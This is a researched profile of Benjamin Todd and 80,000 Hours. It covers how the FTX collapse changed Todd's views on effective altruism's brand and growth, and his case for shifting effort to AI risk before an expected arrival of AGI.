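# Benjamin Todd on where effective altruism should go in the AGI era

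## Todd, 80,000 Hours and the movement he writes about

Benjamin Todd is the co-founder and president of 80,000 Hours, a British charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. It developed alongside effective altruism (EA), which is both the project of using evidence and reasoning to find and do what helps others most, and the movement around it. Two developments have unsettled the movement since 2022. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had made one of EA's biggest donors rich, collapsed amid fraud. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in these debates usually means AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people, also began to look close. Todd has opinions on how both should affect EA's name, its growth and the share of its effort that goes to AI. He has published them in scattered places, and seldom in the Substack newsletter where much of his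 recent writing appears.

EA starts from the idea that some ways of helping do far more good than others for the same money or time, so it is worth comparing them before choosing. People in the movement compare whole problems as well as individual charities. These problems, which they call cause areas, include global health and poverty, the welfare of farmed animals, and catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced AI. The case for putting catastrophic risks first often relies on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Some people work on EA itself, which they call movement building or community building. This mostly means student groups, conferences and outreach, though the EA Forum's *Building effective altruism* page defines it broadly enough to include anything that improves EA "as a practical and intellectual project".

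The EA community is distinct from the ideas. It consists of the people, groups and organisations that identify with EA, and it has its own funders, job market, conferences and online forum. A civil servant can accept all the ideas without ever meeting anyone in the community, and someone who has lost faith in the community's leaders can still give a tenth of their salary to malaria charities.

### 80,000 Hours

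The charity 80,000 Hours is named after the number of hours in a working life: forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. Todd studied physics and philosophy at Oxford, and recalls on his personal site that he was dissatisfied with the university's careers advice and began doing the research himself. He was also the first person after the founders to join Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 he and William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who had helped to start Giving What We Can, turned a lecture on careers into a student society, which became 80,000 Hours. The 80,000 Hours *Author archive* also credits Todd with helping to get effective altruism started in Oxford that year. In an interview 80,000 Hours published about its history, Todd remembered that its first office was on an open balcony above a college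 dining hall, and that a visiting donor's first reaction to a later one was to ask whether it was legal, as it was at the back of an estate agent's.

Todd says the charity now has more than 50 staff and reaches 4 million people a year through free online research, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one advice. He also says more than 3,000 people have switched to more useful careers, including early AI safety researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and elsewhere. These figures come from a founder, and they don't show how many of the 3,000 would have found similar work anyway.

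Careers advice was also a way of recruiting people to EA. To a student who came with a question about jobs, 80,000 Hours argued that the choice of problem matters more than almost anything else about a career. It then offered a ranking of problems, an adviser to talk to and a list of vacancies, many at organisations that EA donors supported. In August 2024, the Forum user JWS described 80,000 Hours as one of the leading sources of the community's growth in a running thread, *JWS's Quick takes* (2023).

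The charity's recommendations changed a good deal in its first few years. It first drew attention by promoting earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. By the middle of the 2010s its staff were steering most readers towards working on problems directly, and in 2016, six years before ChatGPT, they put risks from AI at the top of their list of pressing problems. JWS thought Todd had probably had a hand in the move from global health and earning to give towards longtermism, and that the rest of EA followed. The second claim is hard to test, since philosophers and donors were making the same shift at the time. Todd's posts on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, include one from November 2014 arguing that EA focused on the long run is closer to common sense, and one from 2017 making the case for reducing existential risk. So neither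 his concern with AI nor his charity's is new, though 80,000 Hours did not narrow its strategy to helping the transition to AGI go well until 2025.

Todd ran the charity for ten years. 80,000 Hours (2022) announced in May that Howie Lempel, its chief of staff, would become chief executive and Todd would become president. Todd said he had become less excited about overseeing parts of the organisation's daily running and had asked the board to look into it. His new post had no set responsibilities, but he expected to advise on strategy, write and help with outreach, and he wanted to explore a growing list of other EA projects. According to 80,000 Hours' *Meet the team*, Niel Bowerman is now chief executive and Todd remains president.

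Todd left the top job six months before FTX failed, but he held it for nearly all the years in which the charity had dealings with FTX's founder. Besides writing, he advises an AI-focused hedge fund and projects that aim to reduce AI risk, including the research group Epoch AI. This work gives him good reason to follow the field closely, but it also means that part of his income depends on AI being as important as he believes it is.

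### The collapse of FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried was the most famous person to earn to give. MacAskill suggested the idea to him when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and he went on to work at the trading firm Jane Street and donate much of his pay. After leaving in 2017, he worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs EA's main conferences. He also started a cryptocurrency trading firm, Alameda Research, with Tara Mac Aulay, one of the Centre's leaders. Mac Aulay and many colleagues broke with him early in 2018, partly over his business ethics. He founded the FTX exchange the following year.

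By 2022 he was worth billions of dollars and had promised to give nearly all of it away. 80,000 Hours had profiled him on its website as an example of earning to give, and its podcast ran a long, friendly interview with him that April. His Future Fund, which MacAskill advised without pay, committed about $160 million in its first months, much of it to projects on AI and pandemics.

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Bankman-Fried had let Alameda draw on billions of dollars of FTX customers' money, in violation of the exchange's terms of service. A New York jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

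The Future Fund's staff resigned as the exchange collapsed, and many people who had planned their year around its grants never received them. Some who had received money had to give it back. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed both 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $27 million to the bankruptcy estate. EA also lost a far larger sum that people in the movement had expected Bankman-Fried to give away over the coming decades. Before the collapse, some of them spoke of a "funding overhang", meaning more money than good projects to spend it on. In a Forum post of July 2022, Todd had asked them to stop using the phrase, and within months the overhang had largely gone.

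In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, a Forum post, Todd (2024) summarised the themes of more than 25 one-to-one conversations he had held around the end of that February, mostly with senior managers and researchers, without naming anyone. Donors had less money than before, while the number of AI safety projects worth funding had risen sharply. Funding had also become even more concentrated in Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the foundation that gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Todd therefore thought fundraising, new foundations and earning to give were more valuable than they had been a couple of years earlier, despite the fraud committed by the best-known practitioner of earning to give, Sam Bankman-Fried.

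He went further and guessed that $1 billion in an independent foundation could be worth several times the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. A Forum user, Robi Rahman, asked how that could be true unless Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants badly. Todd replied with some rough arithmetic:

- If the community has $20 billion to allocate, a greater variety of views that improved its future decisions by 10% would be worth $2 billion.
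- If its pool of talent is worth another $10 billion, a 10% gain there adds $1 billion, and he thought people would be easier to attract and keep if their careers did not hang on so few decision-makers.
- A new funder with a twentieth of Open Philanthropy's capital would need to find only one missed grant for every twenty that Open Philanthropy makes. If those grants did twice as much good as Open Philanthropy's marginal ones, its money would count double.

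Another user, Jason, objected that the new funder would have to find such grants consistently, and that overheads would reduce its budget. He also expected Open Philanthropy to change its own giving in response, so the new funder would pay for some things that would have been funded anyway. Todd accepted this last point and allowed that it might take more than $1 billion, but he noted that the three benefits were mostly independent, so one would be enough. The two 10% gains are the weak part of his estimate, because he assumed them without offering evidence and they seem a lot to expect from one funder of that size. His simpler point, that the whole community had a single point of failure after FTX, holds without them.

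### The Substack, and where Todd writes about EA

Todd's Substack was running by 9 May 2024, when he linked from the Forum to one of its pieces, Todd (2024), *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety*. Its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *Benjamin Todd*, gives the tagline as "A guide to the AI transition" and in the spring of 2026 listed 28 issues over two years. The newsletter's purpose seems to have narrowed. Todd described it on an earlier version of his homepage as covering life during transformative AI, "doing good and other topics", and describes it on the current one as being about "what's happening with AI and what to do about it".

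The posts fit the later description. Between December 2024 and July 2025 Todd published twelve, including a case for expecting AGI by 2030, a review of expert forecasts, notes on how fast robots could scale up and advice on how not to lose your job to AI. The 2026 issues that Reletter lists cover whether AGI has already arrived and why it is hard to make AI do what its makers want, and they announce and excerpt his careers book, which Penguin published that May. None of these posts is about EA. Todd does mention the movement in the 2024 piece on AI stocks, but only to warn that a fall in AI shares could hurt AI safety as the 2022 crypto crash had hurt EA, though less severely.

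Todd has more or less explained the silence himself. In a Forum comment about his articles on AGI timelines (estimates of when AGI will arrive), he wrote that most of the wider world had not heard the arguments for short timelines and that his pieces were for those readers, "rather than people already in the bubble". One of the twelve posts, from April 2025, asks readers whether they should quit their jobs to work on risks from AI. 80,000 Hours has asked people that question for a decade, and readers can now come across it on Substack without hearing of EA.

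Todd has given his views on EA elsewhere, mainly on the Forum, where he has published about fifty posts since 2013. Many of the older ones are about the movement: whether it was growing, how it divided its money between causes, and what the argument for it was. He wrote about it less after FTX collapsed. In March 2023 he posted a long account of how the collapse had changed his mind, and of the nine posts that followed up to April 2025, only the 2024 summary of his conversations is about EA. In his comment about the bubble, he also remarks on how movement building now compares with direct AI work, meaning research, policy or other work aimed at making advanced AI go well.

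Interviews add little. In *Benjamin Todd* (2026), a podcast conversation about AI and the book, Jay Michaelson introduced Todd as a key EA thinker who had examined himself seriously after FTX. Michaelson later raised the criticism that EA focuses on distant dangers while nearer harms continue. Todd answered that the worst AI risks would probably arrive before mass unemployment, and did not mention EA.

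In August 2024 Todd posted some remarks about EA on X (formerly Twitter) that JWS took as a sign that an influential figure was deserting the community "when the going gets tough". JWS added that dropping the name while carrying on with the same work would convince nobody. Two days later Todd replied on the Forum, calling the posts "off-hand and unconstructive" and saying that people had read them in ways he had not intended. He apologised and deleted them. It would be unfair to read much into remarks he withdrew so quickly. For his considered opinion he referred readers to the March 2023 post, which he still lists on his homepage among the writing he is more proud of, and he said he hoped to write more.

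## What Todd changed his mind about after FTX

Todd wrote most of his March 2023 post in January, two months after FTX failed and well before Bankman-Fried's trial. He listed 22 ways he had changed his mind, ordered roughly so that earlier ones lead to later ones, and about a dozen changes he had considered but mostly decided against. He spoke for himself, not for 80,000 Hours. He warned that he was giving his conclusions without all the reasoning behind them, which makes some of his numbers hard to check.

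### From dangerous people to a smaller movement

Todd had long known of a theoretical worry that EA might attract people who can do ambitious things but are reckless, self-deluded, deceptive or willing to break important norms. Until FTX, he thought such people had either stayed away or been caught early. Afterwards, he proposed acting as if they made up more than 1% of the community, though he didn't say how he arrived at that figure. Even at 1%, a community of 10,000 would contain a hundred such people, and an organisation that hired 50 staff from it at random would have about a 40% chance of employing at least one.

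Todd no longer believed that people in EA would notice if someone around them was dangerous. He had treated Bankman-Fried's wealth as a sign of competence, and he admitted that a halo effect and his wish to see EA "winning" had biased him. He now assumed that people in EA judge character about as well as anyone else, and he thought many might be worse at it because they project their own good intentions onto others. He still believed the typical member was probably more trustworthy than average. But since nobody can tell the dangerous minority from the rest, he concluded that being in EA shouldn't earn anyone extra trust. He suggested cooperating by default, keeping checks in place, and applying more scrutiny to anyone on your own side who seems to be doing unusually well.

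The trait that worried Todd most was what he called "aggressive optimizing", which combines great confidence in one's own view of what would do the most good with a willingness to act on it even when that breaks important norms. He thought it was especially risky in someone with a radical worldview, which can encourage or excuse the behaviour. His examples of such worldviews included some kinds of EA and utilitarianism, radical socialism, and deep ecology. Because EA asks people to optimise and to rethink ethics, he wasn't surprised that it attracts some extreme cases. He wanted EA's writers to express more humility, even if fewer people read them, and he wanted a simple rule against doing anything that seems clearly wrong by common sense, however good the expected results.

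Todd therefore wanted to rely less on trust and more on governance. He asked for basic accounting, boards that really evaluate the chief executive, and better ways to collect anonymous concerns, though he doubted that stronger protection for whistleblowers would have exposed FTX. He also gave more weight to small signs of dishonesty, and was willing to accept more gossip in order to hear about them. Since character is hard to judge, he preferred to avoid plans that need unusually good people. That made him more sceptical of trying to put people in influential positions, such as jobs at AI companies, where they might have to make a hard decision at a crucial moment.

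All of this lowers the value of recruiting. A community that can't run on trust and is less competent than he had thought will achieve less, and a larger one will contain more dangerous people. Todd also expected the community's damaged reputation and low morale to make recruiting harder. He concluded that borderline efforts to grow the community should end, and thought it plausible that 50% or more of the growth efforts funded in 2022 should not be funded again. He was referring only to work that brings people into a community, not to separate efforts to spread the ideas or build academic fields.

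The 50% figure is rough, and one commenter quoted an earlier version of the sentence with 70% instead. A shortage of money may also explain most of it. Todd estimated that an extra dollar for EA causes was worth about twice as much as in the summer of 2022, and that the standard for funding a project had doubled too. (Capital had fallen about threefold, but he also counted future donations.) Open Philanthropy had estimated that about 45% of its recent longtermist grants would fail its new standard. If community projects resembled those grants, nearly half would have lost their funding even if nobody's opinion of the community had worsened.

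In a comment under the post, Todd listed his mistakes in tracking EA's money. He thought he should have roughly halved the paper value of private startups, compared one market peak with another instead of measuring from a low to a high, and perhaps given more weight to the chance that FTX and Alameda would become worthless. With those corrections, he thought the movement should have planned for a portfolio two to three times smaller than he had estimated.

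### The brand and the identity

Todd expected many journalists and public intellectuals to be sceptical of EA and longtermism by default for some time, and not only because of Bankman-Fried. Most of the public had never heard of EA, but he thought people in the media shape wider opinion over the years. He also thought coverage might get worse as television dramas about FTX appeared. He returned to his older view that EA is not a great public-facing brand. He argued that groups that want broad appeal should therefore dissociate themselves from it, and that EA should accept being "weirder and niche" for now.

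Todd also objected to treating EA as an identity. People who get both their friends and their job through EA find it harder to criticise colleagues and easier to defer to them. Members feel that everyone else in EA speaks for them, although nobody has authority over the whole community. Todd advised people not to think of themselves as "an EA". He was especially wary of people combining things like living in a group house, moving to the San Francisco Bay Area for the scene and having no skills that an employer outside EA would pay for. He preferred to see EA as a set of ideas and values that people engage with as part of an otherwise normal life.

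This made him more inclined to write about specific causes such as AI alignment, or about broader subjects such as having a satisfying career, and less inclined to write about EA. He also thought it more plausible that 80,000 Hours should build its own identity and send more people to communities organised around particular causes, while still introducing some to EA. Three years later he had a newsletter about AI and a book of general careers advice. He had been leaning that way since January 2023, before he published his case for expecting AGI by 2030. The reason he gave then was the downsides of sharing a name with the rest of EA.

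A new name does not protect a community from dangerous people, though. The Forum essay *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, mostly drafted in February 2023, reaches conclusions much like Todd's and goes further, suggesting that communities built around single causes might eventually overtake EA. But it concedes that an AI safety community founded by people from EA would probably have many of the same problems. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone can use that belief to justify extreme acts, including harming AI researchers. This is awkward for Todd, who blames a type of personality combined with a radical worldview, because people with that personality could join an AI safety community as easily as EA and would see the stakes as just as high.

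One person who replied to the essay doubts that the new name would help even with reputation. They argue that FTX may have hurt longtermist work as much as it hurt EA, that AI safety has weaknesses of its own, and that outsiders might see the new field as EA in disguise if it has the same leaders and funders.

### What he did not change

Todd still believed in EA's core ideas, both its values, such as helping others impartially, and positions such as donating 10% of one's income and doing more about existential risk. He thought the FTX founders had violated those values. He attributed their decisions to personality, weak governance and ordinary human failings, and thought critics paid too much attention to philosophy because it was the more novel part of the story. He argued that without longtermism, Bankman-Fried would have done the same things to raise money for animals.

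Todd rejected the argument that people who missed the danger at FTX can't be trusted about dangers to humanity. He wrote that nobody dismisses a pandemic researcher's warnings because the researcher failed to notice a cheating partner. The comparison works best for claims that outside experts can check, and is weaker for EA's judgements about which problems matter most, where the community relies heavily on its own reasoning. Todd said he was tempted to trust all of EA's unusual positions a little less, but settled on no big change in his view of the core ideas. He agreed that it would be a terrible failure if only people in EA ended up working on existential risk.

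Todd also did not think FTX showed that EA should rely less on billionaires. He had wanted a wider range of donors before the collapse but saw no easy way to get one. He wrote that one billionaire is worth about 5,000 Google software engineers who each give 30% of their income, which is more people than the whole community contains.

Todd didn't state a salary. If each engineer earns $250,000 a year and gives away 30%, or $75,000, then 5,000 of them would give $375 million a year. Someone with $1 billion could keep that up for less than three years. A donor who gives away 5% of a fortune each year would need $7.5 billion to match the engineers, and with $1 billion would match only about 670 of them. So the comparison works for a donor as rich as Moskovitz, or as Bankman-Fried appeared to be in early 2022, but it greatly overstates what most billionaires could add. The community may also be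 larger than 5,000, since a commenter on *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* put it at around 10,000. Todd's point still holds, because most people in EA don't earn a Google salary or give away 30% of their income.

Todd was unconvinced by several proposed reforms because he didn't think they would have stopped the fraud. One was to make funding more democratic, but the Future Fund had itself been the strongest promoter of spreading grant decisions among more people. Another was to plan more for disasters. Early in 2022, about 40 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of FTX defaulting on any customer funds that year at 1%, and Todd doubted that further exercises would have done much better.

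### Objections in the comments

Todd had written that he was wrong to affiliate 80,000 Hours with Bankman-Fried as much as he did. The most damaging criticism came from a reader who replied that the charity had also promoted Bankman-Fried with false information, since its podcast had emphasized his Toyota Corolla and his habit of sleeping on a beanbag. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, answered that he had believed the press reports, that Bankman-Fried had not contradicted him, and that as far as he could remember nobody had contacted him afterwards with a correction.

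Others pointed out that some of the charity's staff had worked at Alameda in its early days and left thinking badly of its founder. One assumed that the charity's leaders had known of warning signs since 2018, and asked why Todd hadn't mentioned them. This commenter didn't think anyone could have predicted fraud on that scale, but thought any list of lessons should include the warnings. Todd replied that the 80,000 Hours team was still discussing the matter and hoped to say more later, and that he wished he had done more to investigate what happened at Alameda. He didn't say what he or his colleagues had heard, which is a serious gap in a post mainly about how people in EA failed to act on signs of bad character.

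Another reader thought the community was making too much of one case. Todd replied that one event can justify a large change of mind if you had thought it very unlikely, and added that the other FTX founders had also said they supported EA. Commenters on *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* had a similar dispute. One argued that Bankman-Fried would have gone into finance and committed fraud even without EA. Another answered that a group of about 10,000 people had produced roughly one of history's ten worst frauds, which makes its members some 100,000 times more likely than other people to commit one.

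That calculation proves very little, because it picks the group after the fraud is known. Any small group with one major fraudster in it would produce a similar result. The better evidence in the same reply is that EA members helped by supplying most of Alameda's early money and staff.

Several utilitarians objected to Todd's suggestion that EA should be less welcoming to people who are proudly and enthusiastically utilitarian. They thought Bankman-Fried's ambition and callousness mattered more than his ethics, and that many other ideologies also put one goal above everything. Todd agreed that personality was the main problem. But he argued that utilitarianism is unusually explicit about maximising, and that at least on the surface it weakens the usual safeguards by allowing people to override rules for the greater good. He accepted that "naively optimizing" described the people he had in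 mind better than "utilitarian" did.

A reader asked which other brands had survived a scandal better than EA's, given that most of the public hadn't noticed the FTX scandal. Todd had no full answer, but said the damage was mainly among "the chattering classes" and that anyone who searched for EA online now found far more criticism. He conceded that dissociating from the brand had significant costs, after a reader argued that it would speed up EA's decline. He had also written that Bankman-Fried had little effect on which causes people in EA thought most important, but he basically agreed with a commenter that the Future Fund's easy money had drawn people towards longtermist work.

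### How the forecasts have held up

Todd was right that the hostility would last. In September 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres called EA a dangerous cult and, in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), named Bankman-Fried as the most obvious thing to mention. On the same day, the hosts of a libertarian podcast discussed the question in Reason's *Is effective altruism really a doom cult?* (2026). The conservative site Townhall filed Atwell's December column, *The Inhumanity of Effective Altruism* (2026), under both "Sam Bankman-Fried" and "Anthropic".

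The second of those labels reflects something Todd did not predict in the post. He expected television dramas about FTX to keep the criticism going, but by 2026 critics had a newer target, EA's links to the AI company Anthropic. Torres expected Anthropic's stock market flotation to bring the movement billions of dollars. Torres had turned against EA around 2019, so FTX can't explain Torres's hostility. A few opinion pieces also don't show what most commentators think. Russ Roberts, the economist who interviewed Todd for EconTalk (2026), for example, praised the movement for insisting that good intentions are not enough and that actual impact is what counts.

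Surveys showed less damage than the press coverage might suggest. Rethink Priorities surveys the EA community with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and one of its researchers reported in a reply to *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX* that morale had fallen relatively little. The group's work on people outside EA had found relatively small negative effects among the general population and students at elite American universities. The reply includes no percentages, part of the work was still unpublished, and the researcher acknowledged that people who had left in disgust might not have answered the community survey. Still, the results support Todd's view that the harm to EA's reputation was concentrated among people who closely follow news about it.

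In the comments on his post, Todd said that 80,000 Hours' numbers appeared unaffected and that he had heard the same about applications to EA conferences. New pledges to Giving What We Can were down, which he attributed mostly to the lack of a pledge drive that December. After a reader pointed out that this couldn't explain a weak February and March, he agreed that the numbers were worse than he had expected.

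The Forum user AnonymousEAForumAccount later added that visits to EA's main introductory web page had fallen steadily since FTX, to their lowest level since records began in April 2017, and that the EA newsletter was losing subscribers faster than it gained them. The user then compiled a wider set of measures and found a "clear and sizable deterioration". Todd had advised funders to cut back on recruiting, so the decline may be partly due to groups recruiting less, not only to people losing interest.

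These figures describe the aftermath of the collapse. Later signs are more encouraging but much less precise. The movement still holds large conferences, and *Getting Good* (Levov, 2026), a long magazine report, describes people arriving for one in New York in October 2025. In March 2026, the podcaster Sam Harris, who has long been friendly to EA, discussed its "post-FTX recovery" with MacAskill in the episode *EA, AI, and the End of Work* (Harris, 2026). Neither the conference nor the conversation can show whether EA has regained what it lost.

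### Whether he still calls himself an effective altruist

Todd addressed the subject most directly in 2023, when he wrote that he had "always been queasy" about EA as an identity and was now much more tempted to disavow it, but didn't feel confident that he should. He intended to keep practising the ideas. In a comment, he added that by then he socialised almost entirely with people outside the EA community.

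His public biographies have changed too. When he was still chief executive, his biography on Hear This Idea's *Ben Todd on Choosing a Career and Defining Longtermism* said that he had "helped to start the effective altruism movement". His biography on Penguin Random House's author page for the 2026 book doesn't mention EA. Publicists often write these notes, so they are weak evidence of what Todd thinks. But he also left EA out when he was asked how 80,000 Hours began in The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, a podcast interview released with the book. He said 80,000 Hours grew from a careers lecture in Oxford, and that about six of the 24 or so listeners later changed their lives.

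Roberts came closer to asking him outright when, after praising EA on EconTalk, he suggested that Todd's book was in the same spirit. Todd agreed that doing good is difficult, and described an American programme that took young offenders to see prisons and seems to have made them commit more crimes. Later he said he didn't claim to be a perfect altruist and thinks in terms of "different spheres of my life", only one of which is making the world better. That fits his 2023 advice to make EA one part of a normal life, but he didn't say whether he still uses the name EA.

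## Todd's case for shifting effort to AI, and 80,000 Hours' decision

By 2025 Todd thought AGI was getting close, which gave him a reason unrelated to FTX to doubt the value of growing EA. In a Forum comment that spring, he wrote that timelines had shortened a good deal between 2022 and 2024, and that many people in EA should check whether their plans still made sense. For example, he wrote that general EA movement building "looks less attractive relative to direct AI work" than it used to. This passing remark is about as close as he has come in public to telling the movement to shift its effort to AI. He set out most of the reasoning behind it in four Substack posts between December 2024 and April 2025, written for people deciding what to do with their own money and careers.

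### Why AI, and why soon

Todd's argument depends on a claim about timing, which he made in *The case for AGI by 2030* (2025). AI companies were using about four times more computing power each year to train their best models. Algorithms were also improving enough each year to get about three times as much out of the same computing power, so effective computing power was growing about twelvefold a year. The companies had also learned to train models to reason step by step and to carry out long tasks on a computer.

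Todd expected these trends to continue for about four years, then run into limits on the world's money, chips, electricity and research talent between 2028 and 2032. By then, he thought, either AI would be good enough to speed up its own development or progress would slow. If he is right, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year is unusually high until about 2030 and falls afterwards.

Todd drew the practical conclusions in a summary of a planned careers guide, which 80,000 Hours published as *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*. He listed dangers such as losing control of AI systems, a small group seizing power, and new biological weapons. Only a few thousand people worked on them full time, so he thought one more person could make an unusually large difference. He also argued that AGI could soon make many other ways of doing good obsolete, and that projects which advanced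 AI could do better in five or ten years should probably wait. This argument bears most directly on EA's other cause areas, but it's more convincing for some kinds of medical research than for malaria nets, because a child who needs a net this year can't wait for better technology.

The last of the four posts was about whether readers should quit their jobs. 80,000 Hours' *The case for prioritising AI risks*, an unsigned article that appears to be the same piece, adds that people can often find a job in the field after about 100 hours of reading and conversations, and can go back to their old careers if AI has not transformed the world in five years. Going back is easier for a software engineer than for someone who gives up a laboratory or leaves a charity that can't run without them.

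Todd has never argued that everyone should switch. Some people can't change jobs, and others would be much better at something else. In these posts and the comment, he gave no figure for the share of EA's people or money that should go to AI.

Todd was more specific about where extra money could help in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024), which drew on his recent work recommending grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. More than half of philanthropic funding for AI safety came from Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advises. Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, including Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience and outreach to high school students. Todd guessed that groups in those categories could apply for only about a quarter of the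 available money, and estimated that they had to meet a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the latest grant round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave away more than $19 million, against a target of $5 million to $15 million, but funding gaps remained.

Several of the projects he suggested to donors recruit people. They included training fellowships, a high school programme and Lightcone, which runs the online forum LessWrong. So Todd still favoured paying to bring people into AI safety while he was losing enthusiasm for bringing them into EA in general. 80,000 Hours republished the post in January 2025, noting that Todd had written it in a personal capacity.

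Forum readers mostly objected to the timing. One complained that Todd had opened his AGI article with forecasts from the heads of AI companies, who have every incentive to exaggerate. Another cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all jobs by 2116, and a group of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, whose median date for AGI was 2081. Todd answered that the superforecasters had made their estimates in 2022, before ChatGPT, and that the surveyed experts had also given a 25% chance that AI would do every task better than people by 2032. The critic then asked why he discounted researchers' forecasts while quoting executives'. Asked separately whether he believed OpenAI when it predicted AGI soon but not when it forecast modest revenue, Todd said he didn't especially trust either statement, and that he wrote the article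 to examine the companies' claims.

Since then AI has improved faster than even Todd expected. In the October 2026 update of 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, he recalled an August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September, models had solved nearly all of them. But a computer can quickly check the answer to a mathematics problem. Todd says the best case against his view is that AI may stay poor at long, ill-defined work where nobody can quickly tell good from bad, and that most professional jobs contain a lot of it.

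### Acting now or preparing

In the same comment where he played down EA movement building, Todd warned against planning only for the next few years. He wrote that people can get about ten times more leverage by building career capital (skills, connections and credentials), organisations or movements, so many should prepare to have their main influence in the 2030s, even though that might turn out to be too late.

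For example, suppose someone can do one unit of useful work on AI now, or spend several years preparing and then do ten. If the chance of being ready in time to do those ten units is more than one in ten, preparing produces more useful work on average than acting now. So a person could think AGI will very probably arrive too soon and still be right to prepare.

The result changes if early work is worth more than late work, as it might be while the field is small and governments have not settled on rules. If early work is worth three times as much, preparing is better only when the chance of being in time is above 30%. If it's worth ten times as much, preparing could at best be equally good. But later work has advantages too, since people will know more about the problem and, as Todd points out, may be able to direct hundreds of AI workers. Longterm Wiki's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously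 Higher Leverage* summarises an essay in which the research group Forethought disputes the common assumption that short timelines favour urgent action.

Todd didn't explain where the figure of ten came from, and his careers guide uses a much lower one. He expected valuable opportunities to continue for one to ten years after AGI arrived, which made the period to plan for 4 to 15 years long. Over that period, he thought, spending a year to become 30% more productive was probably worthwhile. With only four years, it falls slightly short, because three years at 1.3 times the output produce 3.9 years' worth of work, compared with 4 for starting immediately. With five years it produces slightly more work than starting immediately, and with fifteen it produces about 21% more. He advised people under 24 to lean towards building skills and people over 30 to lean towards using the ones they have.

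Holly Elmore, a campaigner with the protest group PauseAI, replied that she kept meeting people who had ruled out a PhD because they expected AGI soon. She thought they were wrong to assume they could achieve nothing until they had the degree, since PhD students have time to organise and some authority to speak.

Todd called movement building less attractive but also listed it among the things that can multiply a person's influence tenfold. These remarks are compatible if he meant that its value had fallen but was still high for some people, or that movements other than EA now offer more. In an earlier discussion, he gave two arguments against growing EA that he found more compelling than the risk of another scandal: that EA should first improve its brand and make reforms, and that growing other movements is a higher priority. He also recalled that participants in an EA leaders' survey typically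 expected ten times the resources to produce only about three times the impact, because the best opportunities are taken first.

### 80,000 Hours focuses on AGI

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus its new effort on helping people make the transition to AGI go well. The Forum version, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), appeared under the names of the charity and its chief executive, Niel Bowerman. The charity thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, though far from guaranteed. It also thought that people had a brief chance to influence AGI's development before laws and norms settled, and that it could help more of them use that chance.

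AI was already at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems, so the ranking stayed the same, but the charity planned to do less work on everything else. It said it would probably publish no new articles on topics unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future, do little or no research on careers in other areas, and put less into building the EA community. It planned to do more headhunting for AI jobs. Bowerman explained in the comments that the new video programme would focus on AGI.

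The podcast needed to change the most because it had covered a wide range of subjects, whereas the advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI. The job board would still list jobs outside AI, but more selectively. Old articles would stay online, perhaps less prominently. Work on pandemics or nuclear weapons could still qualify if it helped the world cope with advanced AI, since staff would judge projects by how much they improved the outcome rather than by how closely they related to AI.

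Chana Messinger, a new member of staff who had taken no part in the decision, wrote under the announcement that her colleagues had been talking about the change "for more than a year", so the discussions had begun by early 2024. She didn't say when they decided.

On the Forum, 80,000 Hours said that it was still using "EA values" to decide what to prioritise. In the version on its own website, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, it referred instead to its "core values", which EA principles had deeply informed. This fits Todd's suggestion in 2023 that 80,000 Hours might build its own identity, but it doesn't show that he was behind the change.

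There is no good evidence that Todd made the decision or pressed for it. The announcement doesn't mention him. He was the charity's president, a post with no set duties, and was writing its new guide to AI careers. His article on AGI by 2030 came out the day after the announcement. In the Forum version of the announcement, 80,000 Hours cited other people's forecasts and analysis to support its view of timelines, and promised more in the guide. The website version refers readers to a "new article", apparently his. Todd did supply the fullest public argument for the new strategy, and his views were close to the charity's.

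### Objections and replies

Many people came to EA through global poverty or animals and only later took up AI. One commenter, who worked on AI full time, feared that 80,000 Hours would lose such people. He cited a survey in which about 30% of people in EA said they wouldn't have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause. In *The recent pivot by 80 000 hours to focus on AI*, a student who posts as BiologyTranslated described being one of them. 80,000 Hours' list of problems had led the student from clinical medicine towards work on pandemics.

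Staff admitted that fewer people might find EA through the charity, but said that AI no longer seemed abstract to newcomers and might bring in others. They also pointed to alternatives such as Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. The survey can't show how large the loss would be, because its respondents had already joined and some might have found EA another way. But an advice service that offers a student one main problem is clearly a worse introduction to the idea of comparing problems.

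The same commenter doubted that AI should dominate even if timelines were short. He argued that prioritising extinction risks seems to require longtermism, and that central organisations should leave room for people who reject it. Others replied that people can object to being killed by AI without accepting longtermism. That is true, but it doesn't answer his question, which was whether an extra dollar or worker does more good reducing AI risk than reducing factory farming.

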